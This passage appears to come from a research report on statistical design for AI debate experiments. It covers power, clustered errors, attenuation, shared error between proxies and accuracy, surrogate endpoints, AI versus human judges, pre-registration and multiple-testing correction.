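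1. For each correct judgment, calculate the share of wrong judgments that score below it, counting ties as half. Subtract the AUROC and divide by the number of correct judgments.
2. For each wrong judgment, calculate the share of correct judgments that score above it. Subtract the AUROC and divide by the number of wrong judgments.
3. Add up these values within each question.
4. Square the totals, add the squares together and take the square root.

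The result is the clustered standard error, apart from a small correction for the number of questions. If the judgments on a question tend to raise or lower the AUROC together, their values add up instead of cancelling out, and the standard error grows.

This method accounts for only one kind of group. When judges and questions are crossed, a common solution is to calculate the variance once with clustering by question and once with clustering by judge, add the two, and subtract the variance calculated as if all judgments were independent. If the three standard errors are 0.040, 0.045 and 0.035, the combined standard error is √(0.0016 + 0.0020 − 0.0012), or 0.049.

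Bootstrapping is easier to adapt to unusual measures, such as the share of errors caught at a fixed budget. The researchers draw questions at random with replacement until they have as many as in the original study, keeping all the judgments on each question together. They recalculate the measure, repeat this a few thousand times and take the middle 95% of the results. The free Python library *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) resamples whole groups in this way. For within-question AUROC, a question drawn twice should count as two separate questions, because merging the copies would create extra pairs between them.

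Clustered methods tend to underestimate standard errors when there are fewer than about 40 groups. Carro and colleagues bootstrapped their ten topics to get a 95% range of 49% to 67% for accuracy in one version of the debate. Treating the 89 judgments as independent would give about 48% to 69%. The clustered range is slightly narrower, but ten topics are too few to conclude that the judgments were independent.

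The same researchers used a different method for judges who had discussed a debate in a group. They calculated each group's net change in correct answers, then repeatedly reversed the sign for randomly chosen groups to see how large an overall change chance could produce. A study of confidence could do something similar by subtracting each judge's average confidence from their scores, then repeatedly shuffling the results among the judges of each question. This keeps the differences between questions intact, so it tests only the relation between confidence and accuracy among judges of the same question.

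When no formula fits the design, researchers can estimate power by simulation. They give each simulated question a difficulty and each simulated judge a skill level and a typical confidence. They then generate verdicts and confidence ratings with the relation they hope to detect, run the planned analysis, and repeat this 1,000 times. The power is the share of runs with a significant result. They should also run the simulation with no relation, where about 5% of runs should be significant. If 10% are, the planned standard errors are too small.

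Chandrahas's library can also simulate power, but for the difference in accuracy between two models, so a study of proxies needs its own code.

### What the existing studies could detect

The three studies in the table had other aims, so this comparison is not a criticism of their sizes. The last two columns show the smallest correlation between confidence and correctness that each study could detect with 80% power. The final column uses the planning values above and treats each of the ten topics in Carro and colleagues' study as one question.

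| Debates | Judges | Judgments | Questions | If independent | With dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debates | Up to 19 | 154 | About 107 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Khan and colleagues, both debate protocols | 21 | About 476 | 47 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| Carro and colleagues, main debate protocol | 92 | 92 | Up to 92, on 10 topics | 0.29 | 0.35 |

Michael and colleagues analysed their debates as if they were independent, though they acknowledged that this was not strictly true. Dependence matters little for confidence in their study because few debates shared a question. It could still affect their main result, which was close to the significance threshold. A model that allowed for differences between judges, but not between questions or stories, raised the p-value for debate against consultancy from 0.04 to 0.0487.

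Khan and colleagues collected 953 test judgments, of which 161 were wrong. For a question-level score, about 20 judgments on each of 47 questions carry only as much information as about 196 independent judgments, just enough to detect a correlation of 0.2. Their design is well suited to a within-question analysis, but judges were wrong in only 12% of debates, so the two debate protocols together produced fewer than 60 errors.

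Carro and colleagues had the most judges. They calculated power in advance, but for a different effect, whether a protocol's benefit depends on the judge's prior belief. The calculation called for at least 200 participants, 20 for each combination of five protocols and two prior beliefs, and they ended up with 507. That sample was large enough for its purpose, but each of the three protocols without group discussion had only 80 to 92 judgments. The roughly 220 judgments they used to study confidence were enough to detect a correlation of about 0.19 if the judgments were independent.

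### A costed design for a correlation of 0.2

A study of one debate protocol could use 90 questions with five judges each, for 450 judgments. Thirty judges would each decide 15 debates. All five judges on a question would read the same AI debate, but about half of the judgments would be made with the answers in reverse order. The group of five judges would change from question to question.

Under the planning values, 70 questions are enough, but judges who share a debate may make more similar errors than those values assume. If the ICC of correctness is 0.3 instead of 0.2, a question-level score needs 86 questions. The other four of the 90 questions allow for a few lost judgments.

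Khan and colleagues paid judges $35 an hour and used over 1,000 hours for 6,476 judgments, or at least nine minutes and $5.40 per judgment. The budget below uses the same hourly rate for everyone and allows 12 minutes per judgment. The other times are rough assumptions.

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 100 judgments × 12 minutes | $700 |
| Training | 36 people × 3 hours, expecting 30 to finish | $3,780 |
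| Main test | 450 judgments × 12 minutes | $3,150 |
| Checking the answers | 90 questions × 2 readers × 45 minutes | $4,725 |
| Measuring difficulty without a debate | 90 questions × 20 people × 1 minute | $1,050 |
| Generating AI debates | Allowance | $500 |
| Total | | $13,905 |

The total excludes the researchers' own time and any recruitment fees. Expert readers for technical questions would cost more than $35 an hour.

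Judging the debates accounts for less than a quarter of the budget. Using 15 judges for 30 debates each would halve the cost of training judges, but it would raise the design effect for confidence from 1.52 to 1.82 and leave too few judges for reliable clustered standard errors. Even with 30 judges, the researchers should check those standard errors by simulation. Running a second debate with a new panel for 20 of the questions would add about $700 in judging time.

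With the original planning values, the design has 80% power to detect these correlations.

| Analysis | Smallest detectable correlation |
|---|---|
| Confidence, all judgments | 0.16 |
| Confidence, within questions | 0.17 |
| Question-level score, all judgments | 0.18 |
| Panel agreement, majority verdicts | 0.29 |

If the AUROC of confidence is really 0.63, its 95% range would be about 0.56 to 0.70. The study would probably miss a within-question correlation of 0.13, the size Zhou and colleagues' result implies. Detecting a correlation that small would take about 155 questions and 775 judgments. With enough judges to keep the load at 15 debates each, this would raise the cost to about $23,000.

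## Compare protocols: how many are needed and what noise does to the result

The design costed above tests one protocol, so its 450 judgments would provide only one data point for a protocol-level analysis. In that analysis, the sample size is the number of protocols, and the result is the correlation across protocols between average proxy score and accuracy.

### Small samples of protocols

With few protocols, only a very high correlation can be distinguished from chance. The second column below gives the smallest correlation that is significant at the two-sided 5% level. The third gives the true correlation that a study would detect 80% of the time, calculated with the same formula as for independent judgments.

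| Protocols | Smallest significant correlation | True correlation for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| 6 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| 20 | 0.44 | 0.59 |

A significant result from a few protocols is also likely to be an overestimate. If the true correlation is 0.5, a result from five protocols is significant only if the measured correlation is 0.88 or more.

Collecting more judgments on each protocol doesn't make up for having too few protocols. Saccenti, Hendriks and Smilde (2020), in *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error*, give a chemistry example in which researchers measured two signals repeatedly in five samples of fish extract. With one randomly chosen measurement per sample, the correlation between the signals could be anywhere from −1 to 1. Averaging repeated measurements narrowed the range, but it stayed wide because there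 were still only five samples.

### Noisy accuracies shrink the correlation

Measurement noise also makes the correlation smaller on average, which is called attenuation. The reliability of a measure is the share of its variance across protocols that reflects real differences between them. If the errors in the two measures are unrelated, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of proxy × reliability of accuracy).

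Suppose each protocol has 50 independent judgments, accuracies are near 80%, and the true accuracies have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points across protocols. Real differences then contribute a variance of 0.05², or 0.0025, and sampling adds 0.8 × 0.2/50, or 0.0032. The reliability of measured accuracy is therefore 0.0025/0.0057, or 0.44. Even if the proxy has no noise, a true correlation of 0.8 will appear as about 0.8 × √0.44, or 0.53. Detecting it with 80% power takes 26 protocols, compared with 10 if accuracies were measured perfectly.

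| Judgments per protocol | Reliability of accuracy | Observed correlation | Protocols needed | Total judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 42 | 1,050 |
| 50 | 0.44 | 0.53 | 26 | 1,300 |
| 100 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 18 | 1,800 |
| 200 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 14 | 2,800 |
| 500 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 12 | 6,000 |

The study needs the fewest total judgments when it uses many protocols with few judgments each. In practice, the number of protocols will usually depend on how hard it is to find 42 different ones.

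These figures are optimistic for two reasons. First, the proxy will also have some noise. A proxy reliability of 0.8 would lower the observed correlation from 0.53 to 0.47 and raise the number of protocols needed from 26 to 33. Second, judgments that share a judge or a question make each accuracy noisier than the formula implies. Using the same questions for every protocol helps, because a hard question then lowers all the accuracies together and has less effect on their order.

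Reliability depends on how much the protocols differ. With 50 judgments per protocol, reliability is 0.76 if the true standard deviation across protocols is 10 points, but only 0.22 if it is 3 points. A study of near-identical debaters may therefore miss a proxy that works.

Researchers can estimate the true correlation by dividing the observed one by the square root of the reliability. To estimate the reliability of accuracy, they subtract the average sampling variance from the observed variance of the accuracies, then divide by the observed variance. The correction removes the bias but adds no information. With 26 protocols and an observed correlation of 0.53, the 95% range is 0.18 to 0.76. If the square root of the reliability is 0.66, the corrected estimate is 0.80, and its range runs from 0.27 to above 1, the highest possible correlation. The results should include both the observed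 and corrected estimates with their ranges.

### Use separate questions for the proxy and for accuracy

Attenuation depends on the errors in the proxy and in accuracy being unrelated, but they are related if both come from the same judgments. Suppose confidence correlates at 0.3 with correctness among single judgments. If one protocol happens to get an unusually clear set of debates, its judges will be both more confident and more often right. Average confidence and accuracy would therefore correlate at 0.3 even among identical protocols. With 50 such protocols, that correlation would be statistically significant, although no protocol is better than another.

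The table shows what happens when the protocols do differ. It uses the 50 judgments and 5-point spread from before. It also assumes that confidence has a standard deviation of 15 points among judgments, and that average confidence has a true standard deviation of 3 points among protocols.

| True correlation between protocols | Observed, separate sets of 50 judgments | Observed, same 50 judgments |
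|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.13 |
| −0.8 | −0.43 | −0.30 |

Shared error pushes all three results upwards here, so it exaggerates a proxy that works and partly hides one that points the wrong way.

Online companies have the same problem when they choose a quick measure, such as clicks, to stand in for a slow one, such as a customer's spending over several years. They check whether changes that raised the quick measure in past experiments also raised the slow one, but they estimate both effects on the same customers. Bibaut, Chou and colleagues (2024), in *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments*, show that adding experiments doesn't remove the resulting bias, which shrinks only when each experiment has more customers. Adding debate protocols can therefore make a spurious correlation look more certain.

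The simplest remedy is to calculate the proxy on one set of questions and accuracy on another, as Khan and colleagues did, with every protocol using the same two sets. Splitting only the judgments is not enough, because an unusually clear debate affects every judge who reads it. The researchers should also spread the judges evenly over the protocols. Otherwise, a protocol that happens to get skilled and confident judges will do well on both sets.

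Splitting a fixed budget of judgments in half makes both measures noisier. If the 50 judgments in the example become two sets of 25, a true correlation of 0.8 appears as 0.30. Bibaut and colleagues' jackknife method uses the data more efficiently. A version for debate would pair the accuracy on each question with the average proxy score from all the other questions under the same protocol, then average over the questions. This uses every question in both measures without letting any question's error enter both sides of a pair.

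In *The Noise Is the Signal*, Provenzano (2026) used 262 experiments at the online retailer Zalando to measure how much shared error can inflate a proxy's apparent performance. Provenzano chose proxies using some experiments and scored the decisions they would have led to in the others. The standard way of choosing a proxy got a reward of 0.562 when each decision and its reward were measured on the same customers, and 0.249 when they were measured on different customers.

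The same study gives a reason not to remove shared error when the aim is only to rank many candidate proxies. In one example, proxy A has a true covariance of 1.0 with the slow measure and proxy B has 0.8, so A is better. Shared error adds 1.0 to A's figure and 0.4 to B's. Subtracting it gives the right values but shrinks the gap from 0.8 to 0.2, while the noise from having few experiments stays the same. The corrected ranking would therefore need sixteen times as many experiments to be as reliable as the uncorrected one. In simulations based on the Zalando data, the uncorrected method ranked two proxies correctly 81.7% of the time, compared with 64.3% to 73.0% for methods that removed all of the shared error.

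This works only if proxies with more shared error also tend to be better, as they were at Zalando. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) shows that the uncorrected method can otherwise select a bad proxy because its noise is strongly related to the noise in the outcome. There is little reason to expect that tendency in debate, since a signal can separate right from wrong verdicts within each protocol and still mislead when used to compare protocols. A study might use the uncorrected figures to shorten a long list of proxies, but it should use separate questions to estimate how well the chosen one works.

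### Variants of one model are not independent protocols

Khan and colleagues' 20 debaters were built on only four models, and variants of the same model tend to have similar ratings and similar judge accuracy. The design effect used for judgments therefore applies here too. If 80% of the variance in Elo ratings and 70% of the variance in accuracy lies between models, with five variants of each, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 3.24. The 20 debaters are then equivalent to about six independent ones, and a correlation must reach 0.81 to be significant. If the variants of each model were identical, there would be only four data points and the threshold would be 0.95.

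*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison with five debaters on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics and logic. Two of the debaters were Gemini Pro 1.5 with and without best-of-4 sampling. Stronger debaters led to higher judge accuracy on tasks where only the debaters could read a source text. On the other text tasks, the debaters differed less in rating and judge accuracy, and the overall relation between the two was weaker than Khan and colleagues had found.

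The two versions of Gemini Pro 1.5 are a useful comparison because they share the same underlying model. Best-of-4 sampling appeared to raise the Elo rating but did not significantly raise judge accuracy. One pair is weak evidence, but this result is what we would expect if a higher rating mostly indicates a more capable model, and making a given model more persuasive does little to improve the judge's accuracy.

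A hierarchical model can estimate these two relations separately. At the lowest level, each judgment is right or wrong, with a probability that depends on the protocol, the question and the judge. At the next level, the log-odds of a correct judgment under a protocol are

*a* + *b* × (average proxy for the underlying model) + *w* × (protocol's proxy − that average) + model effect + protocol effect.

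The coefficient *b* shows whether models with higher proxy scores produce more accurate judges, which is what someone choosing between two companies' models needs to know. The coefficient *w* shows whether higher-scoring variants of the *same* model do, which matters to someone tuning one model. With four models and 20 variants, *b* rests on four data points, while *w* rests on 16 comparisons within models. The hierarchical model reflects this in the uncertainty of *b*, but it can't make up for having so few models. The result will also depend on what the researchers assume about how much models differ, so they should try several assumptions.

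The model also reduces noise through partial pooling, which pulls each protocol's estimated accuracy towards the average of similar protocols, and pulls it less when the protocol has more judgments. If a protocol has an observed accuracy of 90%, similar ones average 80% and the reliability is 0.44, the pooled estimate is 80% + 0.44 × 10 points, or about 84%.

Software for fitting such models already exists. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a package called HiBayES and contrasts it with Miller's clustered standard errors, which correct the uncertainty but don't model the separate levels. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) introduces a package that fits a hierarchical model during data collection and stops testing an item once its estimate is precise enough. A debate study could likewise move judges from protocols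 whose accuracy is well measured to those whose accuracy is still uncertain.

### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical researchers have long faced a similar problem. Cancer trials can take years to show whether a drug prolongs life, so researchers often use a surrogate endpoint, such as the time until the cancer grows. They distinguish two kinds of evidence for a surrogate. Individual-level association means that patients who do better on the surrogate live longer. Trial-level association means that treatments with a larger effect on the surrogate also have a larger effect on survival. In debate experiments, a patient corresponds to a judgment, and a trial corresponds to a comparison between two protocols.

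Individual-level evidence can be strong without showing whether a new drug will benefit patients. According to *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment*, one British appraisal reported that patients with no detectable cancer after initial treatment died at about half the rate of other patients. Those patients may have had milder disease to begin with, so the figure doesn't show that a drug that clears more tumours will prolong life. Agencies that decide which treatments to fund therefore give trial-level association the most weight, as *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments* explains.

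Trial-level results are often imprecise. *Progression-free survival 2 (PFS2) as a surrogate endpoint for overall survival (OS)* tested whether the time until the disease worsens again on the patient's next treatment could serve as a surrogate for survival in breast cancer trials. Its correlation with survival was 0.714, so it explained about half of the variance, but the 95% range was 0.204 to 0.893. Germany's institute for assessing treatments judges a surrogate by this range instead of the central estimate. According to *Uncertain magnitude of benefit of early second-generation androgen receptor antagonist treatment*, a surrogate is highly reliable if the lower limit is at least 0.85 and invalid if the upper limit is at most 0.70, so the breast cancer surrogate is neither.

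Few debate studies could pass that test. If the observed correlation is 0.95, the lower limit reaches 0.85 only with at least 15 independent protocols, and if it is 0.90, the study needs at least 86. Noise alone could make the test impossible to pass, because even a perfect proxy would show an average correlation of only 0.66 when the reliability of accuracy is 0.44. Researchers who want to apply such a threshold should use the correlation corrected for noise and its full range.

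According to the same source, researchers should validate a surrogate separately for each class of drug and each stage of treatment. The opposite trends in debate and consultancy are a good reason to validate it separately for each format too.

Researchers use the surrogate threshold effect to estimate how large an improvement in the surrogate must be before doctors can expect longer survival, which a correlation doesn't show. They fit a line across past trials and calculate a 95% prediction interval, the range in which the survival effect of a new trial should fall. *Clinical endpoints in trials of metastasis-directed therapy in oligometastatic cancer* defines the threshold as the effect on the surrogate at which this interval just excludes no benefit.

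A debate study can do the same. Suppose 20 independent debaters have Elo ratings with a standard deviation of 100, accuracy rises by 5 percentage points for every 100 points of rating, and the accuracies are scattered around that line with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. The correlation is then 0.78, but the lower end of the prediction interval for a new debater exceeds the average accuracy only if its rating is at least about 187 points above average. Very few debaters would be that strong, so a proxy with a high correlation could still be of little help in most choices between two debaters. The threshold is more informative to a user than the correlation, and calculating it takes no extra data.

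When researchers measure several debate protocols as improvements over one consultancy baseline, a baseline that happens to score badly makes all the protocols look better than they are. The same problem occurs in some cancer trials, which compare two new treatments with the same control group. *Heterogeneity of progression-free survival surrogacy by sex in randomized trials testing immunotherapy* entered each of these trials as two comparisons and used the control group twice, so any chance error in that group affected both. Correlating the protocols' own scores, rather than their improvements over the baseline, avoids this problem.

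### Machine-translation metrics

Researchers who build translation software rarely have time to ask people to rate every translation, so they use automatic metrics as a proxy. Each year, the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) compares these metrics with human ratings at two levels. At the segment level, which corresponds to question-level analysis of debates, a good metric gives higher scores to better translations of the same passage. At the system level, which corresponds to protocol-level analysis, a good metric ranks whole translation systems correctly.

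A metric can do well at one level and badly at the other. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman et al., 2025) reports tests of metrics on around 20 systems per language pair. The table gives the results for two metrics where human reference translations were available. YiSi-1 measures how similar in meaning a translation is to a reference. The other metric is Claude 4's rating of each translation.

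| Metric | System-level score | System-level rank | Segment-level score | Segment-level rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 | 0.833 | 2 | 0.352 | 31 |
| YiSi-1 | 0.791 | 4 | 0.558 | 1 |

The two scores are different kinds of pairwise accuracy, so the ranks are easier to compare than the scores. Claude 4 ranked among the best metrics for choosing a translation system and among the worst for choosing between translations of one passage. The segment-level score compares only translations of the same passage, just as within-question AUROC compares only judgments on the same question.

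The organisers no longer rely on Pearson correlations at the system level, partly because a few unusual systems can dominate them. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) showed how serious this is using data from 2019, which typically covered 10 to 15 systems per language pair. For English to Kazakh, the correlation between human ratings and BLEU, a metric that counts short word sequences shared with a reference, was 0.85 across 11 systems. Without two outliers it was 0.58, which is not significant for nine systems. For English to German, removing two of the 22 systems lowered one metric's correlation from 0.92 to −0.01. Correlations across only four systems were even less stable. For German to English, BLEU had a perfect correlation with human ratings for the systems ranked second to fifth, but a correlation of −1 for the top four.

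Standard deviations are a poor way to find outliers, because an outlier inflates the standard deviation. Mathur and colleagues used medians instead. Suppose six protocols have accuracies of 50%, 74%, 76%, 78%, 80% and 82%. The median is 77%, and the median distance from it is 3 points. Multiplying this distance by 1.483, to make it comparable to a standard deviation, gives 4.4 points. The protocol at 50% is 27 points below the median, which is about six times 4.4 and well beyond their cut-off of 2.5. The same protocol is only 2.0 standard deviations below the mean, so a cut-off of 2.5 standard deviations would miss it.

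Mathur and colleagues looked for outliers only in the human ratings. A system that people rate as ordinary but a metric rates as terrible is evidence against the metric, so it should stay in. For the same reason, a debate study should look for outliers in accuracy, not in the proxy. It should report the correlation with and without those outliers, and also with each underlying model left out in turn. *Mind Which Bird You Favour* (2026) found that leaving out single systems still changes how recent translation metrics rank, and could not identify the main cause.

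Outliers can also reduce the effective size of a large sample. Provenzano calculated that, for the typical proxy, the 262 experiments at Zalando had an effective sample size of about ten, largely because two of them were outliers.

Pairwise accuracy is a useful addition to the correlation. It is the share of protocol pairs in which the one with the higher proxy score is also more accurate, which is close to what someone choosing between two protocols wants to know. WMT uses a soft version that accounts for how certain each difference is, so reversing two systems that people can barely tell apart lowers the score only slightly. Ten protocols form 45 pairs, but the pairs are not independent, so the uncertainty range should come from resampling the protocols or the underlying models.

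### Language-model judges or human judges

Language models can judge far more protocols than people can. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues used them in place of human judges and made about 5 million model calls across nine tasks. Khan and colleagues had models judge all 20 of their debaters but had people judge only a few protocols. This split is reasonable if AI and human judges respond to protocols in the same way.

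Some evidence suggests that debate helps both people and language models judge more accurately. In Khan and colleagues' study, accuracy was higher with debate than with consultancy for people (88% versus 78%) and for language models (76% versus 54%). But in 2026 experiments by Carro and colleagues, debate made people more accurate, while its effect on language models varied. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9% (p = 0.068) and that of Gemma-3-4B, a small model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

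The models started with far more knowledge than the people, which could explain part of the difference. In another version, the researchers told models to hold a true or a false general belief about each topic, so that accuracy started near 50%.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | +16.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.3% | 60.1% | +9.9 |
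| GPT-4o | 53.8% | 60.9% | +7.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 51.5% | 52.5% | +1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 52.3% | 50.8% | −1.5 |

The choice of model therefore matters even when the starting points are similar. A model told to hold a belief may also not behave like a person who holds it.

A stand-in judge needs to rank protocols in the same order as human judges do, even if its accuracy differs from theirs. Comparing a few protocols can't establish that it does. If researchers measured 10 protocols with both kinds of judge, the two sets of accuracies would need a correlation of at least 0.63 to be distinguishable from chance.

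AI judges can also introduce errors that separate question sets don't remove. Kenton and colleagues noticed that Gemini judges gave GPT-3.5 lower ratings than its abilities suggested, and suspected that the judges preferred arguments from related models. Such a preference would raise the Elo ratings of related debaters without making the verdicts more accurate. Using judges from a different developer than the debaters would reduce this risk. Weak judges are also a poor choice, because Khan and colleagues found that they produced a narrower range of ratings, which makes real differences harder to detect.

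Human judging may be affordable if the true correlation is high. Testing 26 protocols with 50 judgments each is enough to detect a true correlation of 0.8, provided the protocols are independent and the proxy has little noise. At the earlier rate of $7 per judgment, this would cost $9,100, not counting training or the questions used for the proxy. Each judge could see a few debates under many protocols. AI judges would still be useful beforehand for finding protocols that differ enough in accuracy to be worth testing on people. Detecting a true correlation of 0.5 would take 70 protocols and $24,500 of judging, which makes AI judges much more attractive.

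In that case, the researchers could have AI judges assess every protocol and people assess a random subset, chosen to cover low, medium and high proxy scores. They would then use the human scores to correct the AI results. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) examines one such method, prediction-powered evaluation, for translation. In its simplest form, the method takes the average AI score for all the protocols and adds the average difference in the subset (human score minus AI score).

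The better the AI scores predict the human ones, the less human judging the study needs. Suppose people judge 10 of 30 protocols, and the researchers weight the AI scores by how well they predict the human scores. If the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.8 across protocols, the estimate of average human accuracy is as precise as if people had judged about 17 protocols. If the correlation is 0.4, the estimate is as precise as with about 11, so the 20 protocols judged only by AI add almost nothing. Much the same is true of the slope between the proxy and human accuracy, but there the relevant correlation is the one that remains between AI and human scores after accounting for the proxy. The models in Carro and colleagues' study responded so differently to debate that researchers should plan for the lower correlation until they have measured it. The study should report any relation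 found only with AI judges as a finding about AI judges.

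## Fix the analysis in advance and test it on new data

Researchers who have collected several hundred judgments can still choose among many proxies, measures and subsets of the data. If they choose after seeing which combination works best, even a worthless proxy can look good. Pre-registration prevents this by having them write down the analysis before they know the results and deposit the dated plan in a public registry, so any later change is visible.

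Researchers who already have the answer key must keep it separate from the proxy scores. One person can hold the key while the others write the analysis code and run it many times on shuffled labels. AUROC should average 0.5 in these runs, and if it doesn't, the code has a bug. The researchers open the real labels only when the plan and the code are final.

### What to settle before opening the labels

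The table shows what a plan could say for the earlier design with 90 questions and five judges on each.

| Decision | Example |
|---|---|
| Primary proxy | The judge's confidence after the debate |
| Unit of analysis | One judgment |
| Measure | AUROC over all judgments, with a standard error that allows for shared questions and judges |
| Smallest relation worth detecting | An AUROC of 0.60 |
| Exclusions | Judges who fail an attention check or recognise the story |
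| Ties | Tied pairs count as half, and judges cannot report exactly 50% |
| Secondary analyses | Within-question AUROC and panel agreement |

Researchers should base the smallest relation worth detecting on the decision that the proxy will inform. Suppose judges are right 75% of the time and a company can check a tenth of their verdicts. Checking verdicts at random would catch 10% of the errors. If the proxy's scores are normally distributed, checking the lowest-scoring verdicts would catch about 12% with an AUROC of 0.55, 15% with 0.60 and 21% with 0.70. If the company would collect confidence ratings only to catch at least 15% of the errors, it should set the minimum AUROC at 0.60. At 75% accuracy, an AUROC of 0.60 corresponds to a correlation of 0.16, the smallest that the design can detect with 80% power.

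Exclusions need a rule because dropping a few judgments can change the result. Suppose AUROC is 0.55 and 112 judgments are wrong. Ten of these were made with higher confidence than 95% of the correct judgments. If the researchers look at these ten, decide that the judges were careless and drop them, AUROC rises to 0.60.

### A test set opened once

Bulut tested whether early signals in a model's reasoning predict success, and wrote every decision rule into a dated amendment before seeing the outcomes it applied to. Under one rule, the signals would count as useful only if the 95% range for their gain over the difficulty baseline excluded zero. Another rule excluded any run that ended before the 512th token, which removed 15 of the 178 runs. Bulut also split the 89 mathematics problems in advance into 54 for fitting, 18 for validation and 17 for the final test, and used the test set once.

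The amendments also record what went wrong. One pilot check required agreement in all eight cases and found it in only seven, so Bulut recorded a failure. Another stage needed at least six events of a certain kind and produced four. Bulut traced the shortage to how the problems were selected, and changed the selection before collecting any outcomes for the next group. Bulut did not run a planned timing analysis because the test set had only four usable events, fewer than the minimum fixed in advance.

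The planned test used the first 512 tokens and found a gain of 0.026. Bulut later tried four other lengths and labelled these analyses post hoc, meaning they were not planned. The estimated gain was 0.092 with 256 tokens and −0.125 with 1,024, although both ranges included zero. Someone who chose the length after seeing the results could have reported a gain more than three times the planned test's.

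### Eight proxies and three measures

Suppose researchers run 24 tests by measuring each of eight proxies with AUROC, a correlation and the share of errors caught at a fixed budget. If all eight proxies are worthless and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95²⁴, or 71%. In practice the tests overlap because they use the same judgments. But even if the three measures always agreed, eight independent proxies would still give a 34% chance of at least one false positive.

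Holm correction keeps the chance of one or more false positives at 5% or less, even when the tests overlap. The researchers sort the p-values from smallest to largest. With eight tests, the smallest must be below 0.05/8, the next below 0.05/7, and so on. They treat the first p-value that misses its threshold, and all larger ones, as not significant.

For example, suppose the p-values are 0.004, 0.007, 0.02, 0.03, 0.045, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.75. Five are below 0.05. The smallest is below its threshold of 0.00625 and the second is below its threshold of 0.0071, but the third, 0.02, is above its threshold of 0.0083, so only two proxies remain significant. With 24 tests, a smallest p-value of 0.004 would be above the first threshold of 0.0021, and nothing would be significant.

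Carro and colleagues applied Holm correction to their human experiments. In the main debate protocol, the 16-point gain in accuracy remained significant (p = 0.028). Among people who read a debate before discussing it in a group, accuracy rose from 52% to 63% during the reading stage, but this gain was not significant after correction (p = 0.118).

Correcting for multiple tests increases the sample a study needs. Detecting a correlation of 0.2 with 80% power takes 194 independent judgments with a single test, about 314 if the result must pass the first Holm threshold for eight tests, and about 377 for 24 tests. One primary test is therefore the better choice when researchers have a clear favourite among the proxies. They can still report the other seven, as long as they label those results exploratory and test any promising proxy on new data.

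### How to read a weak result

A nonsignificant result doesn't show that a proxy is useless. Bulut's 95% range included both zero and gains large enough to be useful. Bulut points out that the plan set no equivalence margin, so the result shows only that the test detected no gain.

An equivalence bound is the largest relation that the researchers would still consider too weak to matter. For AUROC, they might choose bounds of 0.40 and 0.60. If the whole 90% confidence interval lies between the bounds, they can conclude that any relation is too weak to matter. They use a 90% interval because the procedure combines two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against each bound.

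Suppose confidence has an AUROC of 0.53 on the 450 judgments. With 75% accuracy and the design effect of 1.52 calculated earlier, the standard error is about 0.039. The 90% range is 0.53 ± 1.645 × 0.039, or 0.47 to 0.59, which lies between the bounds. The researchers can therefore say that confidence is not a useful proxy under these conditions. If the AUROC had been 0.56, the range would have been 0.50 to 0.62, and they could not have said whether confidence was useful.

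A result can also be statistically significant but too weak. With about 2,000 judgments, an AUROC of 0.55 would have a 90% range of 0.52 to 0.58, which is clearly above chance but below the bound.

Showing that a proxy is useless can take more data than showing that it works. If the true AUROC is 0.50, a study of 450 judgments has a 65% chance of producing an uncertainty range that falls entirely between 0.40 and 0.60. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 580 judgments, or about 2,300 if the bounds are 0.45 and 0.55.

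Weon and Kang (2026), in *Auditing Proxy-Based Validation Across Text Spans*, used these narrower bounds to check whether simple scores computed from text predicted their intended targets. One score had an AUROC of 0.513 on 2,000 questions, and its 90% range fell within the bounds, so they treated it as no better than chance. Another had an AUROC of 0.508, but it came from only 200 prompts and its range was 0.431 to 0.582, so they called that result undecided.

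### Compare two proxies on the same judgments

To show that confidence beats agreement, the researchers need to test the difference between their AUROCs. Finding that one is significantly better than chance and the other isn't is not enough, because the AUROCs could still be as close as 0.58 and 0.56. The test should be paired because both proxies scored the same judgments.

Suppose a company will send 90 of 450 verdicts to an expert, and 112 of the 450 are wrong. Choosing the 90 by confidence would catch 40 of the errors, and choosing them by agreement would catch 30.

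| | Agreement catches it | Agreement misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence catches it | 25 | 15 |
| Confidence misses it | 5 | 67 |

The comparison between the proxies depends only on the 20 errors that one catches and the other misses. If the proxies were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 15 to 5 would occur by chance about 4% of the time. This calculation is McNemar's test, which Carro and colleagues used to compare the same judges before and after a debate. Treating 40 out of 112 and 30 out of 112 as results from two separate samples would give a p-value of 0.15, and the difference would not be significant at the 5% level.

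The same logic applies to AUROC. If the two estimates have standard errors *s*₁ and *s*₂ and a correlation of *ρ*, then

standard error of the difference = √(*s*₁² + *s*₂² − 2*ρs*₁*s*₂).

Suppose the AUROCs are 0.69 and 0.62, both with a standard error of 0.036, and *ρ* is 0.6. The standard error of the difference is 0.032, and the 95% range for the difference is 0.01 to 0.13. Ignoring the correlation would give a range of −0.03 to 0.17.

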